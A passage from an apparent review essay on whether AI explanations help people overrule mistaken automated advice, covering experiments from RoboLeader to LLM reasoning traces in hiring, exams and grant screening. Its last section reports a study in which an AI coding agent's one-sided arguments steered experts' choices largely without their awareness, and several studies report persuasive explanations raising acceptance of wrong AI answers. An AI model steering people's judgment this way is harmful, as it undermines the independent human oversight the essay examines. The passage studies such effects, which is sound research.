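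They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, and some of the messages on their screen were for other units. Over three missions of about half an hour each, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, 12 right and 6 wrong.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw a reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (improvised explosive device). The third saw the same reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. Another 60 people took part in the second experiment, in which the map also showed hazards on the suggested detour. The reasons were longer, listing every hazard and whether RoboLeader had given it high, medium or low weight.

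| Experiment | What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | Correct decisions, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| 1 | Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| 1 | Reason and time of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| 2 | Suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| 2 | Reason and time of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

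In the first experiment, participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a reason a few words long. They also rejected slightly more right suggestions, but that increase was not significant. If we apply the signal detection formulas to these averages, sensitivity rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, and bias moves from −0.8 to −0.2. Reasons therefore made people less inclined to agree with RoboLeader, whereas in the vehicle missions they made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

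The reason contained nothing new, because the hazard was already on the map. An explanation in Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiment would also have added nothing new, but the RoboLeader result suggests that pointing to something already in view can still help. A busy operator who reads "potential IED" knows what to look for among the commander's messages, and one message can show that the bomb threat has passed. To check the Recommender, students had to compare several numbers on a graph with several symbols on a map. The difference in the effort needed to check may explain why the short reason helped people catch errors and the detailed graph didn't, although no experiment has compared the two in the same task.

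### How a report time undid the benefit

Adding the time of the report brought back most of the wrong acceptances, which rose from 1.14 to 2.65. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Participants knew what the time meant, but nobody had told them how to use it. A four-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. Participants apparently deferred to RoboLeader when they didn't know how to weigh the time.

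In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), the same researchers studied eye movements to learn why people in the first and third groups had accepted wrong suggestions. They concluded that people who saw no reason were probably complacent, while people who saw the reason and the time were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. The type seems the better explanation, since the time added only a few characters to the message. A lender could make the same mistake by telling officers that a credit file is six weeks old but not how old a file must be before they should doubt it.

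Participants' opinions of RoboLeader poorly reflected how well they used it. Those who saw only the reason caught the most errors, but they rated the system less usable than both other groups did and trusted it less than the group that saw the time of the report. A lender that let its officers choose the display they liked best might end up with the one that made them least critical.

### When operators have more information of their own

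In the second experiment, seeing reasons did not significantly change how many wrong suggestions participants accepted. People who saw only the suggestions already rejected five of the six wrong ones, which left little room for improvement. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The groups that saw no reasons received the same messages from RoboLeader in both experiments, and only the map differed. Participants in these groups accepted an average of 3.25 wrong suggestions when the map showed only the current route, and 1.00 when it showed hazards on both routes. Information about the situation reduced overreliance at least as much as RoboLeader's reasons had.

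But the extra information also made people reject far more correct suggestions (3.75 compared with 0.85), and their total number of correct decisions fell from 14.1 to 13.2. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12. This comparison is less secure than one within either experiment because the two experiments recruited participants separately. Still, the result fits Dawes and colleagues' warning about experts who override formulas. The extra facts gave participants more grounds for disagreeing with RoboLeader, and they often disagreed when it was right. RoboLeader's explanations did not correct this, even though they now included the weight it had given to each hazard.

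Longer reasons may also take attention away from other work. In the second experiment, people who saw both the reasons and the report times spotted fewer threats on the camera feeds than people in the other two groups. Ability mattered as well. Participants with smaller working memories, who can keep less in mind at once, accepted more of RoboLeader's wrong suggestions. In the first experiment, people who were good at picturing objects in three dimensions made better decisions than others when they saw the reason alone, but not in the other two groups. Reasons can therefore improve average performance without helping some operators at all.

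### Would professionals do better?

Reviews of this research are more positive than one would expect from the figures for caught errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite three, published between 2020 and 2023, which associate greater transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload. But accuracy in these studies includes both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so reviewers could find an improvement even if operators caught no more errors.

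Most participants in the experiments above were students or other novices. Those who ran the vehicle missions had some instruction and 20 practice runs, and were still improving when the experiments ended. The fuller display helped more in later blocks, so professionals who use a display every day might learn to spot a missing hazard at a glance.

There is some evidence that they do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that studies of experts in more realistic simulations have generally found better performance with greater transparency. They cite work on nuclear power plant control, ship navigation and the supervision of automated driving, as well as a study by Sadler and colleagues (2016) of how far pilots trusted and agreed with an automated flight planner. Agreement is a weak measure of performance here, because it can rise whether the advice is right or wrong.

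Experience also has drawbacks. Professionals usually work with equipment that is right far more often than the Recommender or RoboLeader, and participants in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues appeared to check less when the aid was more reliable. Experience did not protect the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Professionals also tend to do several tasks at once, with little time for each. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with novices, transparency did not offset the harm that extra tasks or severe time pressure did to people's use of advice.

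Experts' jobs may also differ from the students' task. Students in the vehicle missions answered one recommendation at a time and learned immediately whether they had been right. Experts more often supervise a system that is already acting, and step in if something goes wrong. Designers can easily add reasons to a single component, but making a whole work system transparent can change who does what and how a team works together, with unexpected effects on performance. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite researchers on this point including Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), who studied nuclear plant control. Loan officers are closer to the students in that they judge separate recommendations, but they may wait years to find out whether they were right, if they ever do.

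## Do explanations of predictive models help people reject wrong advice?

Researchers wrote the reasons shown to people in the RoboLeader and Recommender experiments. With a real predictive model, such as a classifier for reviews or X-rays, software usually computes the explanation. It may highlight words, lay a colored heat map over an image, or show the factor that most influenced the prediction. Most of the classifiers in the experiments below are several years old and weaker than current models, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to such explanations than of what AI can do.

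### Better scores with more overreliance

Early studies often found that people made more accurate decisions when a model explained its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in each one, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people identified 51% correctly alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

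Some studies don't test wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice was correct, so we can't infer from the improvement in accuracy whether explanations would have helped anyone reject a mistaken diagnosis.

### Beer, books and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which copying the AI would not be a good strategy. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a practice book for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right, close to what people achieved alone. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right.

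Each group had about 100 people. All the groups with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier most. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote a short argument for the recommended answer.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, people did better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. For example, a participant who accepts one more of the AI's 42 correct judgments and one more of its eight mistakes ends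 up with the same score out of 50.

The LSAT result is less surprising given that the researchers wrote an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants could therefore read a competent argument for the wrong answer and, in the basic version, none for the right one. A loan officer who sees only the reasons for refusing a loan is in much the same position.

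In another version, participants saw the evidence for both sides whenever the AI's confidence was low. They disagreed with those recommendations more often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. One likely reason is that the AI was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so being more suspicious of all 25 could lose people correct answers as well as gain them. Better highlights didn't help significantly either, even when a researcher chose the most telling phrases by hand.

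Book reviews were an exception, as highlights raised participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. About 30% of the participants whose comments they analyzed for this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the LSAT.

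### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Clinicians have also struggled to use explanations to catch errors, even when the explanation showed the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

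Each clinician saw nine cases. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), six came with an AI's predictions, three of them from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

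The table gives the results. The accuracy figures are rounded and calculated from the reported changes.

| What the clinician saw | Change from no AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Sound model | +2.9 points | 76% |
| Sound model and heat map | +4.4 points | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 62% |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.0 points | 64% |

The harm from the biased models was about four times as large as the benefit from the sound model. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. The heat maps may still have helped a little, but they clearly didn't undo the harm.

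These heat maps should have revealed the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs, which are a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Nearly 67% of participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so they may not have looked for bias. With a heat map, clinicians also have to work out what the highlighted bones have in common. A sentence such as "this estimate is high because the patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject, and the researchers suggested that text could work better than images.

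Heat maps have added little in other medical studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the last increase was not significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

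### A true reason that hid the mistake

A short phrase of explanation can do more harm than a heat map. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) adapted the RoboLeader task for everyday navigation and got the opposite result from the convoy experiment. Ninety people each looked at 19 traffic maps and chose between their original route and a detour that a simulated AI recommended. The detour was better on 15 maps. On the other four, the disruption wasn't on the original route, so there was no reason to leave it.

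In the experiment, one group saw only the map and the recommendation. The other group also read what the disruption was, such as an accident, and why the AI recommended the detour, such as to avoid a traffic jam. The second group followed wrong recommendations about 25 percentage points more often and right ones about five points less often, so the explanations made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

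The likely explanation is that the reasons did not address what the AI got wrong. Its mistakes were about whether the disruption affected the driver's route, which people could check only by looking at the disruption's location on the map. A phrase about an accident or snowfall did not help them check this and may have made the recommendation sound settled. In the convoy experiment, by contrast, participants could tell from "potential IED" which of the commander's messages to look for. With only four wrong recommendations per person, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the two experiments together suggest that, to help people reject wrong advice, a reason has to direct them to the part that might be wrong.

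Participants didn't seem to notice the effect on themselves. Those who read reasons said on a questionnaire that they were less inclined to hand work over to AI, and 88% of participants across both groups said they hadn't trusted the system blindly.

### Mazes that are hard to solve but easy to check

The main evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a line from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this line passed through a wall.

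The researchers varied how hard the maze was to solve and how hard the explanation was to check. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw the path drawn as a line on the maze, while others had to trace it from written directions ("left, up, right" and so on).

On the small and medium mazes, the line had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the large mazes, people with the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and gave more correct answers overall. On the medium and large mazes, written directions worked less well than the line and no better than no explanation. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

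Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce their results. Suppose a participant considers a correct answer worth 200 seconds of effort. Accepting the suggested exit from the maze without checking takes no time and is right 80% of the time. Being certain of the exit raises that to 100%, a gain worth 0.20 × 200, or 40 seconds. One time in five, a participant who checks the explanation finds an error and then has to solve the maze as well.

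| Maze | Explanation | Time needed to be certain | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 10 seconds | Solves the maze |
| Small | Line | 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 seconds | Checks the line |
| Large | None | 90 seconds | Accepts without looking |
| Large | Line | 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 33 seconds | Checks the line |
| Large | Written directions | 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 78 seconds | Accepts without looking |

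The participant catches the AI's mistakes on small mazes with or without the line, so the line reduces overreliance only on large mazes. A bigger bonus also reduces overreliance. If a correct answer were worth 500 seconds to the participant, being certain of the answer would be worth 100 seconds, and the participant would solve even a large maze without help.

This account fits much of the mixed evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who reads an argument for an LSAT answer still has to think through the question. In an experiment on estimating the calories in a meal from a photograph, the AI's explanation listed the ingredients, and checking it meant estimating the calories in each one. The effort of checking the answer matters, not just the time it takes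 to read the explanation. The heat maps on chest X-rays were quick to look at, but a clinician who distrusted them still had to make the diagnosis.

The effort of checking explanations doesn't fully account for these results. If it did, people would ignore an explanation that was too much trouble to check and do as well as they would have without it. This happened with the written directions. But the LSAT arguments and the traffic reasons made people more likely to accept wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. This may be because a reason like "there has been an accident" can persuade someone who doesn't check it, while a list of turns gives them no reason to believe the advice.

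The mazes also gave people an unusually conclusive check, which a loan officer doesn't have. The line showed a valid path whenever the AI was right and crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In one small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect the crossing could also withdraw the suggestion.

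### Averages across many experiments

Results differ between experiments, so an average across many of them is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

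People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI's output included an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the type of task, how people and AI divide the work, and which of them is better at the task.

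When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, they usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, the AI identified 73% of bird images correctly, people identified 81%, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people who could identify only 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own reached 69% with the AI's help, below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book reviews is consistent with this, since people caught more errors where they could easily judge the answer themselves.

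The finding about explanations has two weaknesses. It comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few experiments to test whether explanations help only under certain conditions, as they did with the large mazes. It also concerns overall performance, which can stay the same while overreliance increases.

A newer analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favorable to explanations. It used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The improvement of people working with AI over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But the analysis covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so it is not evidence that highlights or heat maps have become more effective.

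The result is also ambiguous in the same way as the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticized, because people may simply have agreed more often with a better AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues describe their comparisons between types of experiment as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

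### Liking, reading and using an explanation

Explanations have a better reputation than these results support, partly because studies often measure something other than better decisions. A survey can show that people like an explanation, and eye tracking or questions about its content can show that they read it. But a loan applicant needs the person deciding to use the explanation, which means letting its content change the decision when the advice is wrong.

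When people judged beer reviews in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of those who saw the most carefully prepared explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the group that saw these explanations was not significantly more accurate. The researchers also asked participants how they had used the AI. Of those who had seen explanations and whose answers the researchers analyzed, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% to skim the text faster.

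Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured all three more directly in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. They showed a prototype scheduling system to 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The system recommended six changes to a shift schedule, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. Each participant used two versions, one that listed only the changes and one that also gave a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

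| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Changes accepted, of 6 (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Eleven participants described the reasons as meaningful and useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But the number of changes they accepted and their confidence did not differ significantly between versions. The reasons drew a larger share of participants' visual attention to the advice and left a smaller share for the schedule they needed to check it against. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons may have reassured people, who then relied on them instead of checking the advice independently.

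That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. The version with reasons had more text in the advice area, so people would have looked there longer even if they were checking carefully. The study also didn't score the recommended changes as right or wrong, so an unchanged acceptance rate could reflect good or poor judgment. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

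People can also misunderstand the information they look at. In another part of the study, the system forecast how many staff a ward would need and showed its uncertainty as a shaded band around the forecast. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days were most uncertain, participants often picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest. A note explaining how to read the band did not solve the problem. Adding the band also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7.

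The planners had knowledge that could have justified rejecting a change. One said that a person should look over the schedule because colleagues have many personal wishes about their shifts. The system based its advice on the current schedule, forecasts of staffing needs and absences, and working-time rules. From the explanation "Reduction of overstaffing", a planner could learn which problem a change would address, but not that the system had no information about what the nurse had asked for.

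## Does the written reasoning of a language model help people overrule it?

The reasons in the nurse scheduling experiment were only a few words long, but language models can give much fuller ones. Chen and colleagues recruited 752 people online to test whether reading such reasons helps people overrule a model when they have information the model lacks.

### Hiring with a fact the AI lacked

Participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past candidates, each of whom the company had hired or rejected, and then predicted the outcome for new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, also made predictions from ten past cases. For each new candidate, participants made one decision alone and another after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but got no feedback during the task.

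Each phase had 20 candidates. In the first phase, participants and the AI both had two ratings for each candidate, education and experience, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second phase, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. The researchers told them that the AI did not have it. The true outcomes came from a formula with weights of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality fit. The researchers chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first phase and less accurate in the second.

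A third of the participants saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", followed by the recommendation. Another third read a paragraph of reasoning as well, and the rest read three separate lines of reasoning for the same recommendation.

| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the extra fact | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
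| Agreement with the AI, with the extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between phases | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group overruled the AI more often and became more accurate once they had the extra rating. But people who read reasoning overruled it less, and their accuracy improved less, than people who did not. These differences were statistically significant but small. Over 20 candidates, people who read reasoning agreed with the AI almost one more time, and their number of correct decisions rose by about half a decision less.

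A sample explanation in the paper suggests how this can happen. The candidate has a 1 for education and a 3 for experience. The AI recommends rejection because the company had turned down someone with the same experience rating and a 4 for education. If the new candidate has a 5 for personality fit and the earlier one had a 1, the formula gives the new candidate 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 12.1 and the earlier one 4 + 3.6 + 1.5 = 9.1, so the new candidate is stronger. The AI's reason is true and would be fair for somebody who had only the first two ratings, but a participant with all three should give it little weight.

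### How much the hiring result proves

Because Gemini's raw reasoning was very long, the researchers had a language model rewrite it before it appeared on the screen. They told the model to give "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision" in the extensive version and to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the brief version. Yet some of these decisions were difficult. In the paper's sample data, two past candidates have identical ratings for education and experience, but the company hired only one of them. If much of the raw reasoning was about conflicts like this, the rewriting could have removed the best clue that the recommendation was uncertain.

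The experiment therefore tested tidied reasoning and provides only limited evidence about raw traces. But many products also show users a shortened version, so the results are still relevant to what a loan officer might read.

In the first phase, the AI was the better judge, so agreeing with it more was not a mistake, and Chen and colleagues report that reading its reasoning made people modestly more accurate. That left them less room to improve later. If reasoning raised first-phase accuracy by one percentage point, for example, that alone would account for one of the 3.2 points separating the extensive group's gain from that of the group without reasoning. They also measured agreement across all recommendations, so we can't tell how many of the AI's wrong recommendations each group rejected.

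The participants were not experts in the task. About 60% said they had some experience of hiring, but that would have helped little with a formula the researchers had invented. Specialists might trust their own knowledge more, or, as Chen and colleagues point out, they might be more easily swayed by an explanation full of their field's jargon.

Another limit matters more for the loan case. Reasons helped the loan officer mainly by showing whether the model had counted the applicant's new job, but in the second phase of this experiment, all three groups already knew which fact the AI lacked. The experiment shows that reasoning can weaken people's use of a fact they know to be missing, but it doesn't show whether reasoning would help them discover that a fact is missing.

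### Contradictions that readers can see

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how people respond to contradictions in a model's answers, the kind of clue that rewriting might remove. They first watched 16 people answer questions with the help of ChatGPT. One response contained the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice. When participants noticed such contradictions, they often asked further questions and became less willing to rely on the answer.

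The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of people had answered these questions correctly without help. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

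Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or missing.

This is good evidence for the fourth premise of the argument for showing reasons, that errors show up in the reasons, but only for some errors. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the other nine were coherent cases for something false. The researchers also didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. More capable models may contradict themselves less often, so readers would get this clue less often even though some answers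 would still be wrong.

### Raw traces on exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested raw reasoning traces. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

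There were five groups of 25 people. The rejection rates below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |

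In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the raw trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 0.2 to 0.6. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and lead people to accept answers regardless of correctness. The students on the vehicle missions showed the same pattern, in that the trace improved their judgment overall but didn't help them catch mistakes.

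The experiment is too small to rank the formats by how many errors people caught. People who read the argument written afterwards rejected fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgments, so a difference of four or seven points could easily be chance.

### Screening proposals for a real competition

Many professional decisions, unlike exam problems, have no answer that someone can look up. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, tested AI reasoning on such decisions. As Lane, Boussioux and colleagues first reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 proposals for improving health equity met the minimum standard for the next round.

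The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria that a failed proposal did not meet. Each evaluator was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's verdict alone, and the verdict with a written rationale.

The effect of the rationale depended on the type of criterion. Some criteria were objective, meaning that evaluators could settle them from facts in the proposal, and others were subjective and called for personal judgment. When the AI failed a proposal on objective grounds, adding a rationale did not significantly change how often evaluators followed the AI. When it failed a proposal on subjective grounds, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without. This fits Fok and Weld's account of verification, since the rationale had more influence when evaluators had few facts to check it against.

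The version presented in 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both the group shown only the AI's verdict and the group also shown its rationale made better decisions than the group without AI. Adding the rationale increased compliance further but did not further improve the decisions.

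The latest version is less favorable to explanations. It finds that the AI's verdict improved decisions when shown alone but not when shown with a rationale, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Evaluators who read rationales became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers also found that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules a mistaken recommendation. Wright reports the direction of this effect but not its size.

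Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that in 54% of cases, evaluators working without AI made the decision it would have recommended. Agreement rose to roughly 75% when evaluators saw the AI's verdict, with or without a rationale. These similar rates are compatible with the finding that rationales increased compliance if rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed, with more agreement on rejections and less on approvals.

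The change between versions is a reason for caution. Both versions had the same number of evaluators and proposals, but the group with rationales outperformed people without AI in the earlier version and showed no improvement over them in the later one. The choice of analysis seems to determine whether a rationale cancels the benefit of the AI's verdict or merely adds nothing to it. In both versions, adding a rationale did not lead to better decisions than the verdict alone.

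Quality here also means agreement with a panel of four experts. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so an evaluator who rejected a proposal the panel liked was not necessarily wrong.

The stronger effect on rejections is bad for the loan applicant, because the model has recommended refusal. The officer can also put the model's written case for refusal on file. Okoone adds that people tend to give negative information more weight and that rejection can feel safer because it commits the organization to nothing. A lender that measured only overall agreement with its model could miss this shift.

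### An experiment that favors showing reasoning

The clearest result in favor of written reasoning comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten difficult LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. They earned about 10 shekels per correct answer.

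| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer, students had to reject the AI's choice and then pick the right one, which is harder than only rejecting it. Those who read the AI's explanation corrected about 1.9 of its four errors on average, compared with 1.1 for those who saw only its answer. They were also the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. By the standard of the argument for showing reasons, the explanations succeeded, because people accepted more good advice and overruled more bad advice.

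This differs from Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, in which explanations made people worse at handling the AI's mistakes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 set out the steps from the passage to the answer more clearly than the human experts did, which made it easier for readers to check each step against the passage. Another is that its explanations also helped students understand the wording of the questions. The students were studying science and technology subjects, and the researchers required adequate English but did not test it.

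The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had 20 people, so each correction rate is based on 80 answers. The paper also reports identical test statistics for error correction and for accuracy, so one of them was probably copied by mistake. Even the most successful group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups were not significant. Verbal explanations may suit verbal problems better, since a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes into a picture before checking it. The puzzle and LSAT experiments used different models, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

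*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reported a more typical result from a large behavioral experiment. Narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of people's decisions. The researchers varied how persuasive the narratives were, and no version did better than showing the prediction alone. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

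### Do experts resist better?

In the MIT Solve experiment, rationales influenced both experts and volunteers. But the "experts" were people connected with the organization, such as employees, sponsors and regular reviewers. They may have known little about a proposed medical device, even if they knew a lot about running competitions.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that people without medical training deferred to AI diagnoses of skin disease even when the AI was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. According to DHInsights, the explanations often gave plausible reasons based on ambiguous features of the skin, which convinced laypeople. Clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their judgment, and they tended to use it to re-examine their thinking. Even so, language model explanations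 were not an especially helpful format for improving clinicians' diagnoses.

A clinician can look at the same patch of skin and form a separate opinion. Experts have less protection when the evidence supports more than one answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistical study of cause and effect) a dataset to analyze with an AI coding agent. At each of four points in the analysis, two methods were defensible. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

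The specialists chose the favored method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

None of these choices was an error, because both options were defensible. The experiment had no group that saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so we can't say how much the arguments added. But the result raises a problem with judging oversight from written records. If a loan officer's note gives sensible reasons for a refusal, the officer may have reached them independently or absorbed them from the model, possibly without realizing it.

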